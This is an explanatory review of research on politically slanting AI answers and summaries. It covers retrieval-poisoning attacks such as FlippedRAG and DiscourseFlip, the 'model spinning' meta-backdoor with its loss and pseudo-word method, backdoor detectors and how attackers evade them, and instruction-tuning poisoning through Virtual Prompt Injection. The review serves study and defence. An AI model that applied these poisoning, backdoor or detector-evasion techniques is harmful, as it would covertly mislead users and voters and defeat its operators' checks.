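*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) targets a much broader range of questions than earlier attacks. An attacker who wanted to discredit the Marlow budget could plant material that answers questions about library hours, potholes and Mayor Ruiz's record, without having to change the answer to "Is the Marlow budget fair?" The software maps these related questions, writes persuasive documents that each cover a group of them, and tests its drafts on a stand-in model. This is meant to get around services that take special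 care only with questions directly about a sensitive topic.

### How often the answers changed

Chen and colleagues took their topics from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments for and against policies. A language model labelled each answer as opposing, neutral or supporting. The attack succeeded on 30% to 57% of topics, depending on the retriever and which of three open models wrote the answer. An answer that moved from opposing to neutral counted as a success, so not every success was a complete reversal. Without an attack, 7% to 10% of answers changed when the researchers asked again.

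Topics about government were among the easiest to manipulate, with success rates of 38% to 62%. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only 13 such topics, so each one changes the success rate by nearly eight percentage points.

The researchers also changed 37% to 40% of answers with a much simpler approach, adding one-sided background documents written by a language model. In the same comparison, FlippedRAG changed 53% of answers towards opposition and 63% towards support, although another table in the paper gives 53% for what appears to be the same test of support. Its method for climbing the rankings therefore added roughly 13 to 23 percentage points over the simpler approach.

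Topic-FlipRAG scores an answer's stance as 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral and 2 for supporting. Answers moved by about 0.49 points on average after the attack, but they also moved by about 0.24 between runs without one. The difference of 0.25 equals one answer in four moving by one step. For government and politics, the difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.31.

However, Gong and colleagues defined this measure as the absolute size of the change, which would also count answers that moved away from the attacker's side. The retrieval results are better evidence that the attack pushed in the intended direction. When the attacker could not inspect the retriever, the share of the top three documents that supported his side rose by 16 to 26 percentage points. The researchers deliberately edited the five least relevant documents for each topic. Editing the five most relevant ones worked better, and a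 real attacker would presumably do that.

DiscourseFlip was tested against more realistic competition than FlippedRAG. FlippedRAG's collection had 500,000 documents, but ProCon.org supplied only about 30 passages per topic, and the rest were mostly about other things. Chen and colleagues found that the FlippedRAG attack still worked as they enlarged a smaller collection, but they added general passages rather than thousands of rival articles on the same controversy. For DiscourseFlip, the researchers used a search engine to collect up to 100 passages for each related question. The 11 political topics had 2,167 questions and about 314,000 pieces of text.

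For those political topics, at least one planted document reached the model on 33% to 37% of questions. Answers moved towards the attacker's side on 28% of questions when the attacker wanted opposition and 21% when the attacker wanted support. These results come from one retriever, BGE, with Llama 3.1. Another table in the same paper gives 53% for political topics at the same retrieval rate, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

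The choice of retriever made a large difference. Across all topics, the planted documents reached Llama 3.1 on 39% to 44% of questions with BGE but only 13% to 16% with the Qwen retriever, and the share of changed answers fell from around 30% to around 13%. The 13% probably includes some random changes. An older attack got its documents to the model on only about 1% of questions with the Qwen retriever, yet 4% to 6% of the answers still counted as changed.

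The test system was also unusually easy to sway. Its two models had instructions to answer only from the retrieved documents and to treat them as "the absolute truth". Both were versions that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. A digest whose model had instructions to compare sources and attribute opinions might be harder to sway.

*Confundo* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the success rates. It compared its own attack with FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG on ProCon.org questions, and the two older attacks failed to produce strongly negative answers. But it measured negative sentiment, which can miss answers that oppose a policy in calm language.

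### Defences that researchers tried

The system can paraphrase the user's question before searching, so that text tuned to the original wording matches less well. Paraphrasing reduced FlippedRAG's success rate from 63% (or 53%, if that is the correct starting figure) to 40%. It had less effect on DiscourseFlip, whose documents are written to match many questions and so depend less on the wording of any one. Those documents reached the model on 29% of questions instead of 33%.

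Filters for suspicious text worked well only against crude attacks. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, is easy to detect because it copies the question into the planted document. At one setting, a spam detector caught 98% of PoisonedRAG's documents but only 25% of FlippedRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 7% of unaltered documents. Filters for unnatural language also worked poorly, because most of the planted text was fluent.

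RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and then builds a final answer from keywords that recur across those answers. This defence had reduced the success rate of attacks on factual questions to about 5% or less, but FlippedRAG still succeeded on 40% to 47% of topics. A false answer to a factual question usually depends on one specific name or number, which is easy to filter out if the other answers don't repeat it, but an opinion can survive the filtering because it can be expressed in many different words.

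In the DiscourseFlip tests, Gong and colleagues also had a model rewrite every retrieved document in neutral language. This almost eliminated an attack based on inserted instructions but was much less effective against documents that relied on facts and arguments, since rewriting a one-sided document in neutral language does not add the other side's case.

When they then told the system to stay neutral on the main topic, DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its reach and 45% of its average effect, because many of the related questions did not seem to be about that topic. Reading more documents was not a simple defense either. Planted material reached the model 42% of the time when it read nine documents per question, compared with 17% when it read one. The material's effect on the answers peaked at seven documents and then fell slightly, as ordinary material diluted it.

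### Did the manipulated answers change people's minds?

In all three studies, people used a question-answering service and then stated their opinions. FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG each had 54 participants, and Topic-FlipRAG's were students. Half used a clean system and half used a manipulated one. The table shows their average opinions on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), with FlippedRAG's results converted from its original scale of 1 to 7.

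| Study | Topic | Attacker's aim | Clean system | Manipulated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | Genetically modified organisms | Support | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| FlippedRAG | Corporate income tax | Opposition | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| FlippedRAG | Medical aid in dying | Opposition | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Becoming vegetarian | Support | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Colonizing space | Opposition | 0.76 | 0.59 |

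All five differences are in the direction the attacker wanted, and Chen and colleagues report that their three are statistically significant. But both studies compared different groups of people after they had used the service, so with 27 people in each group, some of the difference could come from opinions they already held. The corporate tax question is the closest to ordinary party politics.

DiscourseFlip's study has a stronger design because it measured opinions before and after participants used the system. It involved 81 students in three groups of 27, with Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James as topics. Opinions stayed largely stable in the group that used a clean system. In the group that used the manipulated system, 52% moved in the intended direction, with an average shift of about 23% on Biden and 24% on James.

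The remaining group used the manipulated system and had the task of looking for deliberate bias:

| What participants concluded | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation aimed at this person | 22% | 7% |
| Manipulation aimed at something else | 52% | 41% |
| No manipulation | 26% | 52% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the attack is well hidden, because few people identified its target. Yet about three quarters of the participants suspected manipulation in the answers about Biden, though most of them named the wrong target. Because no group looked for bias in clean answers, it is hard to tell how much of this suspicion came from noticing the attack. People told to look for manipulation may suspect it even where there is none.

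### From answering questions to summarizing the news

A news digest differs from these test systems in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. Most of the test questions asked for an opinion, such as whether a policy is right, so one-sided documents could easily sway the answer. A digest usually reports what happened. A planted essay on whether taxes are too high may not belong in a report of a council vote, so the attacker would have to supply something that looks like news about that vote.

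The attacker would also have to get his text into the digest's sources. If the digest uses only a fixed list of newspapers, he would have to publish in one of them. A digest that searches the open web is more vulnerable, and partisan sites can appear among its sources even if no one uses these techniques.

In the FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG tests, the planted documents competed with few others on the same controversy. The attacks would probably work less well on a national election, where the summarizer reads only a few of the thousands of articles available. But the tests may represent local news fairly well. A search for the Marlow budget might find four or five pages, and if three of them were planted, they could supply most of what the summarizer reads.

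## Training a summarizer to slant stories about a chosen name

An attacker who corrupts a summarizer once can slant its summaries of any article that mentions a chosen name, whoever wrote it, without planting new documents for each story. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this model spinning, after the public relations term "spin". Their method made summaries more positive and lowered ROUGE scores only slightly, but they tested it on small models and did not measure ideology.

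Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov released the first version of their work, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, in July 2021 and published the final version at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

### A backdoor that keeps the summary plausible

An ordinary backdoor makes a model give a wrong answer when a trigger appears. Earlier backdoors in translation and text generation made the model output a phrase or a wrong word the attacker had chosen in advance, so anyone who read a few outputs could see the mistake.

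A spun summarizer must produce a summary that suits the article and also meets a requirement set by the attacker, such as getting a positive rating from a sentiment classifier. It can do both because an article has many acceptable summaries. If the trigger were "Ruiz", the left-leaning summary of the Marlow budget vote would probably meet both requirements, while the right-leaning one would only suit the article.

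Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the summarizer using a classifier, which can recognise a positive summary but cannot write one. This avoided the need for example summaries that already had the slant the attacker wanted. In 2021, getting those examples meant having people write a favourable summary of each of thousands of articles, and a new politician might not have thousands of articles about him. The attacker could not generate the examples automatically, because a program that wrote such summaries was what he was trying to build.

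### How a classifier can correct a summarizer

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps that reduce some measure of error. To use the classifier's rating as that measure, the attacker has to know how a small change in the summarizer's parameters would affect the rating. But to write each word, the summarizer calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then picks one. A small change in the parameters usually leaves the picked words the same, so the rating stays the same and the attacker cannot tell how to adjust the parameters.

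Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov skip the picking and feed the probabilities themselves to the classifier. The classifier represents every word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each position in the summary, they average these lists, weighting each word by the probability the summarizer gives it. They call the result a pseudo-word:

pseudo-word = p₁ × e₁ + p₂ × e₂ + … + pₙ × eₙ

Here p is a word's probability and e is its embedding. Suppose the summarizer is choosing a noun for the Marlow budget, and each embedding is a single number:

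| Word | Embedding | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| burden | −1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| investment | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pseudo-word | | −0.1 | 0.1 |

No real word has the value −0.1 or 0.1, but the classifier can still process these values. Because the values change smoothly with the probabilities, the training program can trace the classifier's error back to the summarizer and find which probabilities to raise. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and the classifier rates the whole summary at once.

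The classifier's parameters stay frozen because training might otherwise reduce the error by making the classifier more lenient. The summarizer can still choose any word that suits the article, because the method shifts all its word probabilities a little instead of forcing particular words.

### Four errors to balance

The attacker also needs training articles that contain the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov copied each article and its reference summary and put the trigger into the copy. At first they replaced a random word in the article with the trigger. The reference summary then never contained the trigger, so the model learned to leave it out, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to promote a politician. The researchers got better results by replacing every occurrence of a name that appeared in both the article and the summary with the trigger.

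The training program then minimises a combination of four errors:

loss = α × A + (1 − α) × B + (1/c) × [α × C + (1 − α) × D]

| Error | Articles | What it measures | Why the attacker includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Without the trigger | Difference from the reference summary | To keep ordinary summaries good |
| B | With the trigger | Failure on the attacker's test | To create the spin |
| C | With the trigger | Difference from the reference summary | To keep spun summaries close to the article |
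| D | Without the trigger | Failure on the opposite test | To keep the spin out of other articles |

The number α sets the balance between summarizing and spinning, and an algorithm chooses it. The number c reduces the weight of C and D. For example, if α is 0.7 and c is 4, the weights of the four errors are 0.7, 0.3, 0.175 and 0.075.

B and C conflict because the reference summary in C has no spin. If the attacker wants positive summaries of articles that mention the trigger, D goes beyond preserving normal behaviour and rewards negative summaries of all other articles. The results for different values of c show why the balance matters. The original model scored 41.7 on ROUGE-1, and the classifier rated 41.2% of its summaries as positive.

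| c | ROUGE-1 with trigger | Positive without trigger | Positive with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7 | 21.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 40.9 | 32.8% | 55.5% |
| 4 | 40.2 | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 39.9 | 40.9% | 58.6% |
| C and D removed | 1.8 | 40.8% | 99.5% |

At c = 1, the model treated articles with the trigger much as before but made its other summaries far more negative. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used c = 4 in their main tests. Without C and D, the model wrote unusable summaries that shared almost no words with the reference summaries, yet the classifier rated nearly all of them as positive.

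### What happened to BBC articles

The main tests used BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters, and BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The usual trigger was the word "Bolshevik", because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided controversial examples. They put the trigger into each test article and compared the spun model's summary with the original model's. This separates the effect of the training from any effect of the word itself.

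When the trigger was present, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3%, leaving about a third negative, and ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2. When the trigger was absent, the spun model scored almost the same as the original on both measures.

They also trained models to pass other tests:

| Attacker's test | Original model | Spun model with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 41.2% | 65.3% |
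| Negative sentiment | 58.8% | 73.6% |
| Toxic language | 31.3% | 48.9% |
| Insults | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Supports the idea of "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| Supports the idea of "disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% |

The last two test entailment, meaning whether a text supports a given statement. They are perhaps the closest to politics, because an attacker could in principle replace "success" with a statement such as "the budget helps families". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not try full statements like this.

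All these percentages come from the same classifiers that guided the training, so they may partly reflect the summarizer learning the classifiers' quirks. The sentiment classifier was trained on Yelp reviews, which are not much like news. The toxicity classifier rated 31.3% of the original model's BBC summaries as toxic, which seems far too high. No human readers rated the summaries, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left studies of their persuasiveness to future work.

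They also spun GPT-2, a model that continues a text instead of summarizing it. The word "fantastic" appears seven times in the two printed examples, including in a sentence about the South African president's "fantastic protection measures". One would expect this from a model that has learned which words the classifier scores highest.

The printed summaries are more natural but vary a lot in accuracy. One article reported that a lion had escaped from a South African park, and mentioned that a lion at a different park had killed a tourist the week before. The model with positive spin called the escaped lion "badass". The model with negative spin combined the two events in one sentence, which was accurate, but a reader could easily think that the escaped lion had killed the tourist.

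The other example is an article about an election campaign in Livingston, a Scottish constituency that the Scottish National Party had won comfortably at the previous election. The model trained for "success" described the area as a success story of Labour's victory in the general election, although the vote had not yet taken place. This summary still got a ROUGE-1 score of 37.0, higher than the 32.1 for the original model's summary. The small average loss in ROUGE is therefore poor evidence that spun summaries remain accurate.

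### Names and articles that were harder to spin

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a separate model for each of 15 other triggers. They chose common and rare words and word pairs, and added three invented names. This table shows the share of positive summaries when the trigger appeared:

| Kind of trigger | Results |
|---|---|
| Common words | Twitter 69.5%, Mercedes 70.1%, Michael 69.7% |
| Common pairs | Crystal Palace 51.6%, Prime Minister 51.9%, United Nations 50.9% |
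| Rare words | Studebaker 50.2%, Minsky 52.5%, Mozilla 70.7% |
| Rare pairs | Bale Group 68.7%, Westminster Bank 52.0%, David Attenborough 49.6% |
| Invented names | Mark De Man 68.0%, Marsha Mellow 69.1%, Sal Manilla 62.8% |

The most political trigger, "Prime Minister", raised the share by only 10.7 percentage points. But invented names worked well as triggers, so an attacker could use the method for a candidate no newspaper has covered yet.

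A trigger's frequency does not explain the differences. Seven triggers gave results between 49% and 53%, eight gave results between 62% and 71%, and none fell in between. The stronger group also tended to lose more ROUGE. Training may have settled on one of two balances between summarizing and spinning, partly by chance. If so, an attacker who got a weak result for "Prime Minister" might do better by training the model again. Each attempt took little compute, since the researchers used a single graphics card per run and aimed to finish within a day.

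The type of text also mattered:

| Texts | Positive, original model | Positive, spun model with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.7% | 54.3% |
| Short dialogues | 52.3% | 75.8% |
| Patents | 83.6% | 91.7% |
| Newsroom (articles from 38 publishers) | 48.9% | 51.3% |

The weakest result is for Newsroom, where the share rose by only 2.5 points before rounding and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7. The training may have been too short. At four articles per step, 100,000 steps cover 400,000 articles, less than half of Newsroom's training set. The BBC model had twice as many steps and a training set about a fifth the size. For patents, spinning the model also lowered the positive share without the trigger from 83.6% to 44.3%, a change an operator could notice without knowing the trigger.

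Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give two main reasons why spinning can fail. The effect depends on where the trigger appears in the article, which the attacker cannot control, and some articles are so negative that no coherent summary of them could be positive. The second limit would matter a good deal in politics, because the story a politician would most like to spin, such as one about his conviction for fraud, is also one of the hardest to spin.

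The researchers expected newer and larger models to give even better results, but the one comparison they made had mixed results. BART-large, which has 406 million parameters, wrote better summaries than BART-base but showed a smaller rise in positive sentiment (19.8 points compared with 24.6) and a larger drop in ROUGE-1 (2.2 compared with 1.5). Longer training also weakened the spin, and after the longest run only 49% of summaries with the trigger were positive.

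### Getting the spin into someone else's summarizer

A partisan who runs his own summarizer can use a spun model directly, but in a supply-chain attack he has to get the spin into someone else's model. Most organisations don't build language models from scratch. They download models and datasets, use outside code or pay another company to do the training, and any of these suppliers could introduce a spin. If the customer publishes many summaries and the trigger appears in few of them, the problem could go unnoticed for a long time.

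Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three versions of this attack on BBC articles:

| What the attacker corrupts | What the victim does with it | Rise in positive summaries | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data | Trains a clean model on it | 12.5 points | −1.1 |
| A general pre-trained model | Trains it to summarize, using clean data | 6.4 points | −3.6 |
| A finished summarizer | Trains it further on clean data | 3.6 points | −0.3 |

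To poison the data, they had a spun model summarize training articles that contained the trigger. They kept the 79,960 summaries that were both positive and reasonably close to the reference and added them to the original 204,045 examples. Poisoned examples made up 28% of the new dataset, so this attack, like Thota and Nilizadeh's, is realistic mainly for someone who publishes the whole dataset.

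An attacker who targets a pre-trained model doesn't know which articles the victim will use later, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a different news collection for this attack. BART's general training consists of filling in hidden words, and they applied the attacker's test only to those words. When they applied it to the whole text, the model's output soon passed the test, but the model no longer did its main task.

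A rise of 3.6 points is small but probably not due to the choice of test articles, since the margin of error for such a share is about one point with over 11,000 articles. A second training run might still give a different figure, and the paper does not show how much results varied between runs. The victim's clean data also came from the same BBC collection that the attacker used, so the result may not apply to a customer who trains the model on very different texts.

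An attacker who supplies a finished summarizer does best if the customer uses it unchanged, because the spin then keeps its full effect of about 24 points. Further training on clean data removed most of the spin in this test, so it is a useful precaution but not a guarantee.

### Checking a list of suspects

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also designed a detector. It only requires sending articles to the summarizer and seeing the results, so an outsider could use it on a public service. The detector puts each name from a list of suspected names into a set of test articles and compares the new summaries with those from the unaltered articles. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the distance between two lists shows how much the summary changed.

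The detector averages this distance over all the articles for each name, then looks for names with an unusually large average. Its formula is

anomaly index = (x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the name's average distance and M is the median of these averages across all the names. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of how far the names' averages lie from M. A few extreme names hardly affect these medians, so one real trigger cannot raise them enough to go undetected. The detector flags a name if its index is above 2.24.

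Suppose the median distance is 0.30 and the MAD is 0.02. A name with an average distance of 0.35 gets an index of 0.05 / 0.0297 = 1.7, so the detector ignores it. A name with an average of 0.40 gets 3.4, so the detector flags it and marks the model as spun.

In the test, the detector searched a list of 40 large US companies and correctly picked out "Twitter" in three models with different kinds of spin. One of the models also reacted strongly to "Facebook", probably because the two names have similar meanings.

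The threshold of 2.24 is rather low for a long list. If the indexes of harmless names followed a bell curve, about one in 80 would exceed it by chance, and a list of 40 independent names would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Zhou and Tan found that replacing Trump's name with Biden's changed the summaries of models that nobody had attacked, so a very famous politician might cause a false alarm on any list. An operator should treat a flagged name as a reason to read the summaries and, if possible, to run the same test on a trusted model.

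An attacker who knows about the detector can train the model to change its summaries less by putting more weight on C in the existing loss. However, this also weakens the spin. At the most cautious setting in the paper, the trigger had no effect on sentiment.

The biggest limitation is that the test needs a list of possible triggers. For politics, the list could easily start with all 535 members of the US Congress, and testing each name on 1,000 articles would take about half a million summaries. The list would also need governors, candidates, parties, bills and phrases such as "Prime Minister", and the test would still miss any trigger that nobody thought to include.

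### Looking for a name nobody suspects

Newer methods try to find triggers without a list of candidates. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner has a model write freely and checks the text for traces of a trigger the model memorised in training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. But those backdoors produced a fixed output, whereas a spun summarizer writes something different for each article.

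Backdoors that react to a topic may be harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely written texts had anything to do with the backdoor.

Another method searches a model's parameters for signs of a trigger, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used it on two small models and found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Attackers who adapted their training to the method could push the trigger off the top of its ranking. The method also requires access to the parameters, which a customer who rents a model does not have.

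A backdoor triggered by a person's name is still hard to detect. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 chat models with backdoors, including some that turned hostile whenever a particular person came up. They describe this as the stealthiest attack in their collection, because it is invisible to anyone who does not already suspect that person is the trigger. Their best search method tried about 24,000 random word fragments on models with other kinds of trigger. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had added that trigger to the list of candidates.

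A trigger can also affect more names than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to drop its safety restrictions in response to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" then had the same effect in up to 97% of attempts. If a summarizer's spin spread to other names like this, a campaign to flatter Biden would also flatter Trump. The spin would be less useful politically and easier to find, since testing any of the three names might expose it.

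### From positive summaries to partisan ones

Sentiment differs from stance, so a positive summary does not necessarily favour the politician whose name triggered it. If the trigger is "Ruiz", a sentence praising her opponent Hale would also pass the sentiment test. An attacker would do better with a classifier that measures stance towards a named person. The attacker might also use several triggers, with positive spin for allied politicians and negative spin for their rivals, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested only one trigger at a time.

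The attacker could slant summaries ideologically by replacing the sentiment classifier with one that distinguishes left-leaning from right-leaning text. No published study appears to have done this with a trigger in a summarizer, but several have used ideology classifiers to control summaries openly and for harmless purposes.

The closest is Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*. They wanted summaries of several political articles to reflect the articles' overall leaning. Their classifier gives each text a score from 0 to 1, the probability that it is conservative, and the summarizer earns a reward for matching its sources:

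reward = −|score of summary − average score of articles|

Two further rewards favour summaries that preserve the content and read well. This training reduced the average gap between summary and articles from 0.161 to 0.139, while ROUGE-1 hardly changed (43.8 before and 43.7 after). An attacker could replace the articles' average with a fixed target of 0 or 1 and apply it only when a trigger appears. But this would require a much bigger change than the 0.02 that Lei and colleagues achieved, and the content reward would probably work against it. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) also added political terms to a summarizer's training loss, to make its summaries more neutral.

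Liu and colleagues built a summarizer that is meant to preserve an article's political leaning. It uses a frozen political classifier in almost the same way as model spinning, but while writing the summary instead of during training. They warn that the same method could push summaries towards partisan extremes, and planned to restrict access to their model for that reason. The control is far from reliable, though, since even the classifier used to steer the summaries put only about 55% of them in the same category as the original article (left, centre or right).

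Human readers were harder to convince. Cao and Wang (2021), in *Inference Time Style Control for Summarization*, used ideology classifiers to steer BART towards left- or right-leaning headlines. For a paragraph about the Obama administration's plans on gun violence, the left-leaning headline spoke of moves to "curb gun violence" and the right-leaning one of tightening "gun control laws". Raters then read 80 pairs of headlines and said whether the two took different stances and, if so, which was which:

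| Headlines | Pairs that seemed to differ | Sides identified correctly, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| Steered by the classifier | 42.5% | 53.9% |

When readers saw a difference between the steered headlines, they did little better than guessing at which leaned left and which leaned right. A spun summarizer could easily have the same problem. Baly and colleagues showed that political classifiers often learn the habits of particular outlets, so a summarizer trained to score well on such a classifier might learn to imitate an outlet's style without taking its side. However, even the human-written headlines were hard to tell apart, and a summary of several sentences leaves more room for slant.

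An attacker may no longer need a classifier, since current language models write partisan summaries on request. The attacker could have one write slanted summaries of articles that mention a politician, then train a summarizer on a mix of these and normal summaries of other articles. Hughes and colleagues made their hostile chat models in much the same way, using examples written by Claude. The method worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters, though they tested answers to questions rather than summaries.

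Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov later worked with Zhang, Zhang and others on *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024), which tested an attack with explicitly partisan aims. They altered the pixels of images so that a model's answers about them would take a chosen political side. They call this the equivalent of model spinning for an unmodified model. ChatGPT wrote the partisan answers used as training targets, which avoids the problem that pseudo-words were meant to solve. When the attacker wanted a Republican slant, 18% to 45% of the answers had one, depending on the model. For a Democratic slant, the range was 15% to 38%. Without the attack, no answers had either slant. The test covered only 15 images and three older models, and the attack transferred poorly to GPT-4o.

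Attackers may also be able to control a newer model's ideology more directly. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern of internal activity in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing the pattern while the model was writing shifted its output. A summarizer's operator could presumably set the software to do this only when an article contains a chosen name, without retraining the model. The model's files would then contain no backdoor to find, because the slant would come from the software that runs the model.

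## Poisoned training data in general-purpose chat models

Most AI summaries now probably come from general-purpose chat models, not from the specialised summarizers that researchers used to test model spinning. An attacker could slant a chat model by tampering with the examples that teach it to answer requests. In experiments, a few dozen such examples made a small model much more negative about Joe Biden, and 200 economics answers moved a large one left or right on unrelated topics. These studies scored free-form answers to questions, and no published study appears to have tested whether the same poisoning would politically slant summaries of a given article.

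### Teaching a model to obey a prompt nobody typed

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which means training it on thousands of requests paired with good answers. Many developers download these pairs or pay other people to write them, which gives an attacker a chance to insert poisoned examples.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe an attack on this stage. The attacker wants the model to answer questions about a chosen topic as if each one came with an extra instruction, such as to describe Biden negatively. He prepares the training examples in four steps:

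1. A language model writes varied requests about the topic, such as one to analyse Biden's health care plan.
2. A capable "teacher" model answers each request with the slanted instruction added.
3. The attacker deletes the instruction and keeps the original request with the slanted answer.
4. He mixes these pairs into an ordinary training set.

No training example contains the instruction, so the model has to infer it from the answers. The trigger is the whole topic, so the attacker doesn't have to guess how users will word their questions.

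An operator could get a similar effect with a partisan prompt, but a leak or the logs could expose him. A slant that comes from training leaves no such prompt to find.

### Results for Biden and abortion

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on Alpaca 7B, an early open chat model. They replaced 520 of its 52,000 training examples (1%) and gave the trained model 200 new requests on each topic. ChatGPT then rated the sentiment of each answer towards the topic. The table shows the share of negative answers:

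| Topic | Clean model | Clean model with the instruction | Poisoned model | Teacher with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 34% |

The poisoned model was more negative than a clean model that was openly given the instruction, and almost as negative as the teacher model. Alpaca was poor at following instructions, so poisoning would probably have less of an advantage over an open instruction with a current model, and the attacker would mainly gain secrecy.

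Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to manipulate because the model had already been trained on so much text about it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new topic. If so, a little-known candidate may be an easier target than a president.

The attack needed very little data. With 26 poisoned examples, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52, 40% were. The attacks on summarizers described earlier altered or added a much larger share of the training data. This attack may have worked with so few examples partly because only seven of Alpaca's original examples mentioned Biden, leaving little clean data to counteract the poisoned examples. In a test with 0.5% poisoned data, adding the same amount of clean data about Biden cut the negative answers from 44.5% to 21.5%.

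However, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen a backdoor if they resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. The two results are compatible because clean answers about Biden contradict the poisoned examples, while clean answers about other people may help the model learn to treat only Biden differently.

The slant hardly spread to other politicians. Negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. Because the clean model was already much more negative about Trump than about Biden, an auditor who compared only those two would have found the poisoned model more even-handed than the clean one.

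Answer quality was a stronger hint of the poisoning. GPT-4's average rating of answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, while its rating of answers to general requests barely changed. An operator would have to test the targeted topic to notice the drop.

Larger models were no safer. Yan and colleagues used a less resource-intensive training method to poison models with up to 65 billion parameters. The largest gave negative answers about Biden 40.5% of the time, compared with 33% for the smallest. For abortion, the rates were 28% for the largest and 16% for the smallest, though clean models of those sizes already gave negative answers 15.5% and 12.5% of the time.

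Negative answers about Biden can reflect criticism from the left as well as the right. In one printed example, the poisoned model's answer includes critics' view that he has not done enough about gun violence, a complaint more typical of the left. The abortion test is probably a better measure of ideology, since it concerns an issue rather than a person.

### Filtering out the poison

A slanted answer often fits its question badly, because the instruction that explained it is gone. Yan and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every training example and kept only those with high ratings. This reduced the dataset from 52,002 examples to about 9,200. The table shows how much poison was left, with the number of examples calculated from the percentages:

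| Attack | Poisoned share after filtering | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about Biden | 0.15% | 14 |
| Negative about abortion | 0.70% | 64 |
| Positive about abortion | 0.90% | 83 |
| Positive about Biden | 1.14% | 106 |

The filter reduced the slant from the negative Biden attack to about the level of a clean model. It was less successful for abortion, perhaps because a one-sided answer about a moral dispute doesn't look inaccurate. It failed to single out flattery of Biden, discarding flattering examples at a slightly lower rate than ordinary ones.

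Asking the poisoned Alpaca model to avoid bias had almost no effect. When Yan and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's training service, the same request reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%. More capable models may respond better to such requests, but an operator can't rely on the requests to undo the poisoning.

### When the model's builder is the attacker

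*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who builds a slanted model and offers it for others to download. The attacker controls the training data, so he can poison as much of it as he likes. The researchers poisoned between 5% and 100% of the examples and ran over 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama 2 7B.

They compared topic triggers with token triggers, which are particular words, such as "truck" or "honestly", that have to appear in the request. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the answers on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13 on every topic. These are the averages for models trained to be negative, across four levels of poisoning:

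| Method | Trigger | Abortion | Joe Biden | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Preference training (DPO) | Topic | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at making a model negative, but the evidence is mixed. Ordinary fine-tuning with a topic trigger did no better overall than the word triggers. Virtual Prompt Injection did best, but it was the only method that used answers written by GPT-4, while the others used Llama 2's. The quality of the model that writes the answers may therefore matter as much as the kind of trigger.

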